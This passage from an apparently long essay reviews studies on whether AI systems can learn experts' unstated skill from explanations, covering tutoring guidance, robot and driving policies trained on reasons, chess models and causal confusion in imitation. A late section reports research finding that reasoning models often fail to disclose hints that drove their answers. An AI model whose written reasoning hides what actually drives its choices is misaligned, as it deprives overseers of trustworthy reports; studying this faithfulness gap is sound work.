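The 61% to 89% is an estimate of how much one kind of search can put into words. No expert wrote criteria for the study, so experts' reasons could convey less than this or more. The search had thousands of labelled examples and could keep adding criteria until they stopped helping, while an expert who justifies one decision has a few minutes and mentions what comes to mind. The surgeons who left out most of the steps when they taught could supply many of them when questioned, which suggests that recorded justifications would convey less than the machine's list. But an expert may also know something that the search missed.

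The study also measured preferences, which are judgements of finished work, while an AI that imitates an expert needs a policy, a way of choosing what to do. In Go the difference is fairly small. The board has only a few hundred points, so a program with a master's ranking of every possible move could play by choosing the top one. But nobody can list and rank every possible story, and a writer who knows that readers like a surprise at the end still has to think of one. For tasks like writing stories, criteria that predict most of the judges' preferences may convey much less of the skill of producing the work.

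### When stated criteria do the choosing

A small gap in the scores can still lead to many different choices. In 16 tasks, people had chosen from groups of texts, such as the answers to one question. Spangher and colleagues used the criteria and the full model separately to select one text from each group, and the full model's selection matched the human choice more often in 13 of the 16 tasks. The difference was largest for citations, at 17 percentage points. When the two selections differed on that task, the full model's matched the human choice 4.4 times as often as the criteria's.

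They also studied texts written by language models, where a developer might use criteria to decide which outputs to reward. For each prompt, three models wrote 18 candidates under six sets of instructions, and the researchers added real human answers. The text that the full model scored highest ranked at about the 70th percentile on the criteria, while the text that scored highest on the criteria ranked at only about the 60th percentile on the full model. For a story about a necromancer, the top text on the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the top text on the full model was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each text came around tenth out of 22 in the other ranking.

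Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. On their reading, choosing texts by stated criteria loses unstated preferences, while choosing by the full model keeps most of the stated ones. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. No people judged the generated texts, so the full model may have been wrong about which were better. The full model could also use the criteria scores, while the criteria model had no information about the remaining preferences, so the asymmetry is partly a product of the design. Finally, the researchers selected from a fixed pool and did not train a model on either ranking. Training could push the outputs further towards whatever scores well on the criteria.

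Christiano's evaluator could likewise reject a good move because no human has stated its purpose.

### Guidance inferred from tutors' replies

If experts leave things out of their explanations, a language model might be able to work out what is missing by studying what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using 700 mathematics tutoring conversations with pupils in the first to fifth grades of American schools. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. The dataset includes the reply a novice tutor gave and the reply an expert said they would have given.

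The researchers who built the dataset had also interviewed expert tutors and condensed their reasoning into three steps: identify the error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is meant to achieve. Cho and colleagues treated these steps as the experts' best effort at explaining themselves. They then had the language model GPT-4o write rival guidance and gave each version to people with no experience of tutoring mathematics:

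| Guidance | Based on | Limited to three steps | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Not applicable | 99 |
| The experts' own | Interviews | Yes | 87 |
| GPT-4o without conversations | The model's general training | No | 85 |
| GPT-4o with conversations | Novice and expert replies | No | 91 |
| GPT-4o with conversations, three steps | Novice and expert replies | Yes | 94 |

All the novices saw the same three examples of expert replies, and those given guidance also read how it applied to the examples. Each novice then replied to five pupils' mistakes. In a parallel test, GPT-4o wrote the replies using the different versions of the guidance. Cho and colleagues report that in both tests, guidance drawn from the conversations led to better replies than the experts' own guidance, and that it brought novices closer to the experts' scores.

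They take this as confirmation of Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell. The result suggests that the experts' replies contained something useful that their three steps left out. But GPT-4o put it into words that novices could use, so at most the experts had failed to state something that could be stated.

Even that may be unfair to the experts. GPT-4o could compare novice and expert replies to the same mistake, which makes the differences easier to spot. An expert in an interview may not know what novices get wrong, a problem Collins called mismatched salience. Cho and colleagues also name "flexible output structures" among the conditions for success, so some of the advantage may come from letting GPT-4o use any number of steps. The fair comparison limits both to three steps, and a result that depends on dropping that limit is weak evidence of knowledge that experts can't express.

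The scoring is another reason for caution. GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies in one of the tests, and rated every reply for usefulness, caring and how human it sounded. Language models are known to favour text from their own family. To guard against this, Spangher and colleagues used a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the candidate texts. Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of eight human tutors, who together scored 40 conversations. The tutors agreed well with one another about overall quality and less well about what sounded human. A check of this size can show whether GPT-4o's ratings broadly match people's, but it could easily miss a modest bias towards replies that follow GPT-4o's own advice.

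Manner can also raise the scores on two of the three ratings. According to Cho and colleagues, the guidance from conversations mainly captured how experts communicate, which may be what an interview about decisions would leave out. They ran several checks, including comparisons with general advice on correcting students and with tips on teaching writing, and concluded that GPT-4o had learned more than a style. But they didn't measure whether pupils learned any mathematics, so we can't tell whether the guidance conveyed the experts' skill at teaching or mostly their tone.

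Exclusions may also have biased the comparison with unguided novices. The researchers recruited 100 people for each group and excluded those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check on the guidance. The groups with guidance each lost between 6 and 15 people, while the group without it lost one. The remaining guided novices may therefore have been more attentive, which would make any guidance look better. This matters less for comparing GPT-4o's guidance with the experts', since both groups faced the check.

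A further interview could help show whether the tutors were unable to state the advice or just hadn't stated it. The researchers could show each tutor pairs of novice and expert replies, ask what distinguishes them, and only then show the tutor GPT-4o's version of the advice. If the tutors gave the same advice after seeing the contrast, they would have left it out earlier because of how the interview was done. If they could not, but recognised the advice when they read it, they would be like Carlson, the chick sexer, when he saw the sketch of the bead.

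## Do AI systems learn better policies when they are trained on explanations?

The novices in the tutoring study could read advice and try it on the next pupil, but an AI in Christiano's procedure gets explanations only as training data. It may or may not learn to act better from them. Few researchers have tested whether it does, because imitation learning seldom uses words. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) reviews 31 methods in detail and lists text as the expert's data for only one.

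Most of the tests so far have found that explanations improve a policy. But this doesn't show that the explanations conveyed an expert's skill, because they can help in several ways:

- **Better representation.** By learning to produce explanations, a system may come to pick out useful features, such as which object matters, that it could in principle have learned from the actions.
- **Extra computation.** A system that writes something before it acts does more processing for each decision.
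- **Missing information.** The explanations may contain something that the recorded situations and actions do not.

Explanations convey skill only when they supply information that is otherwise missing, and that skill is the expert's only if the expert gave the explanation. In most of the experiments, a program, an annotator or another AI model wrote the explanations.

### Early experiments

The earliest of these systems, *SentiMATE*, learned from comments by human chess players. Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy (2019) started with about 300,000 moves that players of widely varying strength had discussed online. They kept the comments that judged a move's quality and used a language model to sort them into praise and criticism, which left about 15,000 moves marked good or bad. A second network learned to predict the mark from the board before and after the move. The resulting program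 came out ahead in 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random.

That is a low bar, and Kamlish and colleagues did not train the same network without the comments, so we can't tell how much the comments helped. The comments did add information, since a record of a move doesn't show whether it was good. But the program used only the judgment of each move, not the reasons for it. Later work in this line, such as *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)* (2024), used chess textbooks.

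In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) put simulated agents in a room with four objects and rewarded them for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object. A program described the objects and explained why the agent's choice was right or wrong. The agents learned to predict these explanations but did not need them when tested. In a three-dimensional room, agents trained with explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time, while the others stayed close to chance. The agents learned from rewards rather than demonstrations, so this was not strictly imitation. In later work, the group drew on image-captioning systems, which don't need a program that is given the answer.

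Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, came closer to Christiano's procedure. Their agent moved through a maze of rooms on missions such as finding a purple box. A hand-coded solver provided a million demonstrations, and fixed rules translated its internal state at each step into a sentence such as "open red door to explore". The agent learned to generate the sentence and then choose an action in the light of it, by minimising:

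−2 log p(thought | situation) − log p(action | situation, thought)

This is the objective for putting the reason first, with the sign reversed and the reason weighted double. The agent learned much faster than one trained on actions alone, and its lead grew on missions that were longer or more complicated than those in training. An agent with almost the same network but no thoughts to imitate also did worse, so the extra parameters don't explain the difference.

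The solver had no tacit skill, because its plans were already lists of steps that the rules could put into words. When Hu and Clune gave the trained agent the solver's thoughts during a test, it performed almost perfectly even on the hardest missions, so most of its failures without them came from generating the wrong thought. The invented Go learner had the same problem when it had to work out the expert's reason for itself.

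The thoughts also helped Hu and Clune find a fault. An early version of the agent did well in training but then kept switching between the same wrong plans. Reading its output, they realised it had trained only on correct thoughts and had never practised recovering from a mistake. They fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training. This is the kind of diagnosis Christiano hoped for, though it was easy here because the agent's actions nearly always matched its thoughts.

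Hu and Clune expected the method to do best with videos of people who talk while they work. The larger systems that followed in robotics and driving have mostly used reasons written by AI models.

### Robots that learn from reasons and then omit them

Writing out reasons before every movement slows a robot down, so Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested whether a robot could learn from reasons and then act without them. Their robots run on a network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces motor commands. The training text for each action includes a plan, the current subtask, the direction of the next movement and the positions of objects. In this line of work, general-purpose AI models typically write the text by annotating recordings, so the people who steered the robots do not explain their actions.

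In the standard method, the robot generates the text and then an action that depends on it, and only the action affects the world. This is already what Christiano meant by discarding the justification. Chen and colleagues went further and tested versions that never generate the text in use. Every version had access to the same demonstrations and reasons and used the same amount of computing power. On a set of 90 simulated tasks, the results were:

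| Version | How it trains | Reasons in use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Reason, then action | Yes | 90.8% success |
| Reasoning dropout | The same, but some examples omit the reason | No | 89.4% success |
| Pre-training | Reasons alone, then actions alone | No | +5.4% |
| Scaffolding | Reasons appear as input, but the robot does not learn to predict them | No | +2.9% |
| Co-training | Half the examples teach reasons, half teach actions | No | +1.9% |
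| Empty tokens | Meaningless filler replaces the reasons | Filler only | −3.8% |

Figures with a plus or minus sign show changes relative to a robot trained on actions alone. Full reasoning and dropout both gained more than any of these.

Dropout did nearly as well as full reasoning, so most of the benefit on these tasks must have come from training rather than from the text the robot generated while performing them. The filler, which added computation but no content, made the robot perform slightly worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to produce meaningful reasons gave the robots better internal representations. They tested the filler only on a fairly small model, and note that similar filler has helped language models in other work.

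Co-training helped the least. This suggests that the version of Christiano's procedure in which the action comes before the reason may also gain little, since there too the reasons can improve the actions only because the same network learns both. Chen and colleagues suspect that a network that learns both at once may use largely separate parameters for each. Pre-training avoids this because the network has to learn actions using parameters it has already used for reasons.

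The plan and the object names also hardly varied within each of the 90 tasks, so a robot could have memorised the reasons. On real robots with more varied tasks, the versions that trained with reasons but acted without them still beat the robot that trained on actions alone, but full reasoning did best. When Chen and colleagues switched off the text in the dropout version, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or bumped into things. However, the versions that acted without the text ran about three times as fast.

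The generated text probably helped by dividing a hard decision into easier ones, such as finding the carrot and then moving towards it. It can't have given the robot new information, because the robot worked out the carrot's position from the same camera image it used for everything else. So computation does seem to help on varied tasks, provided that the intermediate steps are relevant. An AI that learned Go from justifications might likewise need to generate "there is a ladder" before each move, even if nobody read it.

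### Driving with reasons written by onlookers

Drivers seldom explain themselves as they drive, so a developer who wants their reasons has to get someone else to supply them. NVIDIA selected 700,000 video segments for the driving system described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and paired the car's movements in each with a short explanation. Human annotators checked or wrote about a tenth of the explanations, and AI models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest.

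A human annotator first watches the two seconds before a driver's decision and marks anything that might have influenced it, such as a stopped car. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a list of 15 types, and writes a sentence linking it to what they marked. This order prevents explanations from citing events that had not happened yet, and the list prevents vague explanations. Earlier driving datasets included reasons such as "sunny weather" and advice to be cautious.

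NVIDIA's checkers assess whether the stated cause would logically explain the decision, but they can't determine whether the driver had it in mind. If a driver slowed down because of something in the way a pedestrian was standing, and the annotator noticed only the crossing, the explanation would mention the crossing and pass the check.

NVIDIA compared systems that learned the car's path alone with systems that also learned to generate the explanations. A further group learned to generate short labels such as "gentle decelerate" before the path. Each system proposed six paths, and NVIDIA measured how far the best one was from the car's real path over six seconds. The average errors in metres were:

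| Test | Path alone | Labels and path | Explanations and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, with route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |
| Ordinary cases, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary cases, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary cases, no route, larger model | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |

The explanations helped in every test, and most in the hard cases, where they reduced the error by 0.126 metres, or nearly 13%. With explanations, the car also left the road in 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, down from 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell only from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error.

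The labels produced part of this gain without giving any reasons. Software computed them from the car's recorded motion, so they added no information beyond the path itself. Even so, they reduced the error in the hard cases by 0.066 metres, about half as much as the explanations did. For the larger model, they achieved about 70% of the explanations' improvement, though in one test they made the error slightly worse. Apparently, a system can do better just by choosing a general action, such as "slow down", before it works out the exact path.

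The other half of the gain might come from information in the explanations, but that information could be GPT-5's general knowledge of driving rather than something from the drivers. GPT-5 was trained on a great deal of text about traffic. When it writes that a car should wait at an all-way stop because another car arrived first, it states a rule that a small driving model might take a long time to infer from recordings.

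NVIDIA also tried to improve the explanations directly, by rewarding the system when another AI model judged that its reasons agreed well with the reference explanations. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the driving error also rose slightly, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. (These errors are larger because they count the system's most likely path instead of the best of six.) The error fell to 1.92 metres only when NVIDIA also rewarded the system for moving as its reasons implied. A developer therefore can't assume that better explanations will lead to a better policy.

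### Reasoning that develops from rewards

A developer can also train a model without explanations by rewarding it for getting the right answer. The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It started with a language model that had learned to predict text and gave it no examples of how to reason. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checked the answer using methods such as comparing it with the correct one or running the model's code. The program also checked the output's format, but nobody judged the reasoning.

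The training method compares several attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, each attempt is scored by its reward minus the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each right attempt a score of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes everything in the right attempts more likely, including any reasoning that led to the answer. The model can therefore come to use a useful way of reasoning more often, even if no human has ever written it down.

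DeepSeek left out human-written reasoning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, takes this as a demonstration that reasoning can develop without human-annotated examples. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained another model, R1, starting with a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. After a round of training with rewards, DeepSeek trained R1 on about 800,000 more samples, which combined the best of the model's own answers with other material. The last round of training rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

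This makes it plausible that human-written reasoning can be a constraint, but does not establish it. R1 differs from R1-Zero in several stages of training, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the human-like examples. DeepSeek chose those examples largely for readability, and a few thousand are not a fair test of what a large set of experts' reasons could do. R1-Zero also started from a model trained on an enormous amount of human text, which must have included many worked solutions and explanations. The rewards may partly have taught it when to use them.

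The method also needs answers that a program can check. That suits mathematics, programming and chess, but no program can check whether a story is moving, and the outcome of a doctor's prescription may take years to appear. Since the rewards don't favour human reasoning, a developer has no reason to expect the method to produce a system that behaves as a particular expert would.

### Chess with and without words

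In chess, a model can learn moves with or without reasoning, and an engine can grade any move. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compared the two methods on three small language models. One version of each model learned to give the best move directly. Another wrote out its reasoning and received a graded reward for its move from a chess program. The versions that reasoned played better, which the paper treats as evidence for the value of reasoning. But the graded rewards also provided information about how good their inferior moves were, while the other versions were trained only on the best move in each position. This extra information could account for some of the gain. Even the better versions lacked long-term strategy.

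*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) examines what a model should learn before reinforcement learning. The strongest model in the study had first learned to predict only the best move, so it did not need to start by imitating written reasons. A model that had first learned sequences of several moves played about as well, and its reasoning agreed better with the moves it chose, so a developer who wants to inspect the reasoning would probably prefer it.

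Reasoning can also be done without words. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model learned first from records of human chess games, then from artificial traces that set out several possible lines of play before settling on one, entirely in chess moves. De Groot's players could report this kind of calculation, but not how they chose which moves to consider.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to measure how well a model chooses which chess moves to consider. Its models analyse a few candidate moves in words before choosing one, and the researchers count how many of an engine's top moves are among the candidates. A model could learn from this score to pick better candidates, which is the skill that Keres and Alekhine left out, without anyone explaining what makes a move worth considering.

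*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports on QUEEN, a language model that explains the moves it recommends. After 32 games against a range of engines, QUEEN was rated more than 450 points above one of Google's general-purpose Gemini models, but below Leela, a neural-network engine that gives no explanations. The paper attributes QUEEN's shortfall against Leela, which it calls "verbalization debt", to the difficulty of expressing an expert's hidden knowledge in language.

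Having to explain its moves may be part of why QUEEN plays worse than Leela, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Leela's network was built only for chess, and a language model might play worse than Leela even if it never had to explain anything. Training QUEEN's own network to play without explanations and comparing the two versions would better measure how much explaining weakens its play.

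Text can influence a model's choice of move. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) gave models plausible explanations from other puzzles, and the models became less likely to choose the correct move. Developers therefore have reason to worry about poor explanations in systems that write before they act, although this result is only limited evidence that the models' own explanations are faithful.

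### Which gains came from information in the words?

The experiments that compared training with and without explanations can be sorted by the most likely cause of the gain:

| Experiment | Who wrote the explanations | Most likely cause of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues, odd one out | A program | Representation |
| Hu and Clune | Rules that translated a solver's plans | Representation and useful intermediate steps, perhaps with some information about the plans |
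| Chen and colleagues, simulated tasks | Mostly AI models | Representation |
| Chen and colleagues, real robots | Mostly AI models | Representation and useful intermediate steps |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | AI models and annotators | Intermediate steps, and probably some general knowledge from the AI models |

The clearest case of missing information is another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents trained without explanations relied mostly on colour. Others trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature. When tested in rooms where a different object stood out for each feature, these agents followed the feature they had learned to explain more than 85% of the time.

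No amount of further training of the same kind could have settled which feature to use, so the explanations must have done so. Experts' reasons could do the same if they were true. For example, they could distinguish between Plymouth doctors who withheld a drug from smokers for different reasons.

The explanations in this experiment were complete, and they were sure to be true because the program that wrote them followed the rule the researchers had chosen. An expert's reasons may be false or incomplete, and *Tell me why!* warns that making a system follow simple explanations strictly could be harmful in some very complex fields. Its agents were less exposed to this risk because they only learned to predict the explanations and did not have to act on them.

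Explanations also worked better when they responded to what the agent had just done. Descriptions of other objects in the same room helped less, and explanations taken from unrelated rooms didn't help at all. In the hardest tasks, where agents had to experiment to find out which feature mattered, they learned only from explanations of their own behaviour. This is a reason to ask experts to comment on the AI's moves as well as their own.

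None of these experiments compared a policy trained on experts' own reasons with one trained only on the same experts' actions. SentiMATE used human comments but did not make this comparison. Even if the reasons improved play, the gain might not come from the experts' own knowledge, since meaningful text of any origin can improve a system's representations. To test this, a developer would need to train another copy of the system on reasons written by an outsider, such as another strong player who saw only the position and the move. If the expert's reasons produced better play than the outsider's, they would have conveyed something the outsider could not supply. For a move that the expert explains as "good shape", the two copies would probably do equally well, because the outsider would write the same thing.

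## What does an AI learn from the part that nobody explains?

When an expert explains a move only as "good shape", the AI still has the move to learn from. Given enough such moves, it may acquire the skill that the expert could not describe. It may also learn a pattern that matches the expert's choices in the recordings but fails elsewhere, or learn to give reasons that don't influence what it does.

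### Skill learned from moves alone

The best-known success is in Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board. Its first network learned from about 28 million positions in games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online server, without any explanation of the moves. In positions it had not seen, the network chose the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program and less than 1% for guessing.

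Strong players often choose different moves in the same position, so no program could predict them all, and the 57% doesn't measure how much of the players' skill the network learned. But the network alone played at roughly 3 dan, well below the people it had copied. It chose each move in about three milliseconds without looking ahead, and AlphaGo reached professional strength only with search and further training on games against itself.

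The network was especially good at proposing moves for the search to examine. A version trained further, with rewards for winning, beat the original in more than 80% of games but guided the search less well. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans pick a more varied set of promising moves. Keres and the other grandmasters in de Groot's sessions could hardly explain how they picked theirs, yet a network acquired a useful form of the same ability in Go by copying moves.

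AlphaGo is weaker evidence against Christiano's example of the ladder breaker, which he thought an AI would struggle to learn from moves. The programmers had written code to work out whether a ladder would succeed, and they gave the network the result as an input. They also compared networks of the same size that received different inputs:

| Inputs | Human moves predicted | Games won against AlphaGo's network |
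|---|---|---|
| Stones and when players placed them | 54.7% | 30% |
| The same, plus the empty points next to each group | 54.7% | 38% |
| All inputs, including ladders and captures | 55.4% | 50% (the same network) |

The ladder and capture inputs improved prediction by less than one percentage point but had a much larger effect on game results. We can't tell how much of the larger effect came from ladders. But a few moves can decide a game while hardly affecting average prediction accuracy, so an AI can predict an expert's moves well and still lack an important part of the skill.

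Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity to find out what it has learned. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, looked for human Go concepts in a similar network that had learned only from moves. They collected 458,182 comments from reviewed games and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether a comment would contain a given term. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.91 for "pincer" (an attack on a stone approaching a corner), 0.80 for "ko" (a repeating capture) and 0.67 for "eye" (an empty space surrounded by one player's stones), but only 0.58 for "force".

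The probes predicted Go terms better than they predicted ordinary words, and better than probes on an untrained network did. So the network had learned distinctions that players have names for, although nobody had given it the names. Probes on a second network, which had learned by reinforcement instead of imitation, scored very similarly. This suggests the concepts are useful for playing Go well, whether or not a program copies people.

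A concept can score low even if the network has learned it, because reviewers seldom point out an eye that everyone can see and sometimes mention things that never happened in the game. Probes also measure only correlation, so a high score does not show that the network uses the concept to choose moves. More importantly for tacit skill, this method can find only concepts that reviewers put into words, so it will miss anything the network has learned that players have no term for.

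### A cue that works only in the recordings

An AI can also predict well despite having learned the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings showing both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network may learn to brake when it sees the light and ignore pedestrians. When the network drives, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the network doesn't brake. If the camera didn't show the dashboard, the network would have to learn from the road.

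De Haan and colleagues call it causal misidentification when a learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what caused it. They tested this in simple control tasks and video games by adding the player's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. Across the tasks, networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did.

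They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. One network saw where its car had recently been, and the other did not:

| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures vary a lot between runs, but the network that predicted less accurately drove better on every measure. Testing an AI only on more of an expert's recordings therefore can't show a developer how much of the expert's unexplained skill it has learned. The test has to let the AI act, so that it faces situations its own actions have produced.

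A true reason could prevent the mistake. A driver who says "I'm braking for the pedestrian" tells the learner which part of the picture matters, much as the explanations in Lampinen's odd-one-out experiment showed agents which feature to follow. But the learner gets no such reason for the part of the skill that nobody explains.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy doesn't require the expert to explain what he looks at. If a scene has ten features, the expert might be responding to any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of them. The researchers train one network that can act on any of these combinations, look for situations where the resulting actions differ most, and ask the expert to show what he would do there. If no expert is available, they try out different combinations and see which earns the most reward.

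Newer systems also have this problem. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) proposes a new remedy and tests it on a robot arm that learns to pass a cube from one gripper to the other. During training, six other cubes with fixed colours and positions lie nearby, all irrelevant to the task.

### When the expert knows something the learner can't see

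In the driving example, the pedestrian was at least visible. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the expert relies on information that the learner never receives. In the simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A system that learns from recordings of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When it has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it and concludes that the prize is inside.

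A second example shows how the error can persist. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best but is somewhat careless, playing it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a system has learned this behaviour perfectly and begins by choosing machine 3 at random. If the expert had chosen machine 3, the probability that it was the best would rise from 20% to 60%. The system makes the same update after its own choice, even though that choice was random.

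Now suppose machine 3 doesn't pay. The system's estimate falls to 33%, which is still twice its estimate for any other machine. If it had learned only from the result and not from its own choice, the estimate would have fallen to about 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds in which a system makes this mistake, and in two of them it settles mostly on a wrong machine. In three runs without the mistake, it finds the best machine each time. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why the error occurs.

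Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions," where "reasons" means the hidden facts that guided the expert, whether or not he mentions them. Their training method lets the learner act and then asks the informed expert what he would have done there. Christiano's procedure is similar in this respect. When developers have only recordings, more data of the same kind won't solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues left that case open, though they expect little harm where the recorded situation reveals nearly everything the expert knew.

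An AI may be unable to use the hidden fact even when a justification states it. Suppose the baker who judges loaves by smell does write "smells done", but the AI has only a camera. In the recordings, the phrase is strong evidence that a loaf is ready because the baker has smelled it, but the AI is guessing when it writes the same phrase. If half of the equally brown loaves are done, the AI might write "smells done" for half of them at random, confidently take those out and be wrong about half of the loaves it removed. Ortega and colleagues warn that language models can treat their own earlier words as evidence in this way, which can happen when a model writes a justification before it acts.

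### Reasons that play no part in the choice

The baker's reason was true of the baker, but the Plymouth doctors often cited family history even though it hardly affected their ratings. An AI that imitated such a doctor perfectly would also cite family history while giving it little weight. Training would not correct this, because the AI's words and actions would both match the doctor's.

An AI that imitated the doctor less perfectly might act on the reason it copied, so that writing "family history" made it more likely to prescribe. Its explanation would then be more truthful than the doctor's, but its prescriptions would be less like his. When experts rationalise, an AI that copies their reasons and acts on them departs from the experts' own policy.

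Researchers have measured the faithfulness of language models, meaning how often their written reasoning reflects what drove their answers. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, its reasoning should mention the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models disclosed the hints they used in only 1% to 20% of cases. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Young, which found faithfulness scores between 39.7% and 89.9% across 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

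Other tests change the reasoning itself. As *Lie to Me* (2026) explains, researchers can cut a model's reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after serious damage to the reasoning, it probably did not depend on that reasoning. The results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single faithfulness rate applies to all AI systems.

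These studies establish that models often give unfaithful reasons, but not that they learned to do so by copying people's rationalisations. There are other possible causes:

- **Rewards for correct answers.** *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that reinforcement learning with such rewards lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. A reward that depends only on the answer gives a model no incentive to describe how it got there.
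- **Answers that come first.** Other work it cites found that models can settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. The reasoning is then unnecessary, even if every step in it is valid.

Young found that how developers trained a model predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. This suggests that training affects faithfulness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of copying reasons. To test that effect, a developer could record the actions of a program whose real reasons are known. One AI would train on the actions with those reasons, and another on the same actions with plausible but false ones. The developer would then change the facts each AI cites and see whether its actions change. Hu and Clune's maze agent, which trained on a solver's real plans, nearly always acted in line with its stated thoughts. That is encouraging, but it covers only the case of training on real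 reasons.

### Moves that are easy to defend

Christiano's evaluator could affect the AI's actions as well as its reasons. Because it reads the reasons, it can be stricter with actions that make no sense to it, as he intended in his Arbital essay. But it could also be stricter with good actions that are poorly explained, and the AI would then drift towards actions that are easy to justify.

This is an inference from the design, and it does not hold for every evaluator. Suppose a master can say no more than "good shape" about 20% of his moves. A perfect evaluator would not treat the same rate in an AI as a sign that it isn't human. But suppose the AI plays the explained moves perfectly and makes a recognisably inhuman blunder on half of the unexplained ones. It can then pass for human more often by playing fewer unexplained moves. Under the standard objective for generative adversarial networks,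 the best share of unexplained moves is about 15% instead of 20%. The AI makes fewer blunders at that rate, but it also gives up some good moves.

An imperfect evaluator could cause a larger drift by learning to treat a weak explanation as a sign of a machine. There is indirect evidence that trained judges make this sort of mistake. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which systems learned from people's comparisons what to reward in three robot tasks. Even with many comparisons, the systems confused what people valued with things that merely accompanied it. An evaluator that reads justifications might likewise confuse a fluent reason with a good move.

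Two other experiments are relevant. In the NVIDIA driving experiment, rewarding better explanations improved the explanations and slightly worsened the driving. In the other, selecting texts by stated criteria favoured different texts than using a model of people's full preferences. But neither experiment used an evaluator that tries to tell humans from machines. To test the drift directly, a developer could train one AI against an evaluator that reads reasons and another against one that sees only moves. If the drift is real, the first AI should play fewer of the moves that masters rate highly but cannot explain.

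### Thoughts supplied afterwards

If experts leave out their thinking, a developer could ask an AI to fill it in. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat ordinary text as the compressed result of longer thought. They split mathematical web pages into short passages and had the language model GPT-4o-mini write the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each one. They then trained a small language model on the passages together with these inferred thoughts.

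In the notation they use, X is the text and Z the missing thought, and the model learns the probability of both:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

In about half of the training examples, the thought comes before the passage, which teaches the model to think and then write. In the rest, the thought comes after the passage, which teaches the model to infer a thought from a finished text. Inferring thoughts lets the model produce new training data for itself.

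On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results were:

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The original pages | 5.7% |
| Paraphrases in a step-by-step style | 19.4% |
| The original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% |

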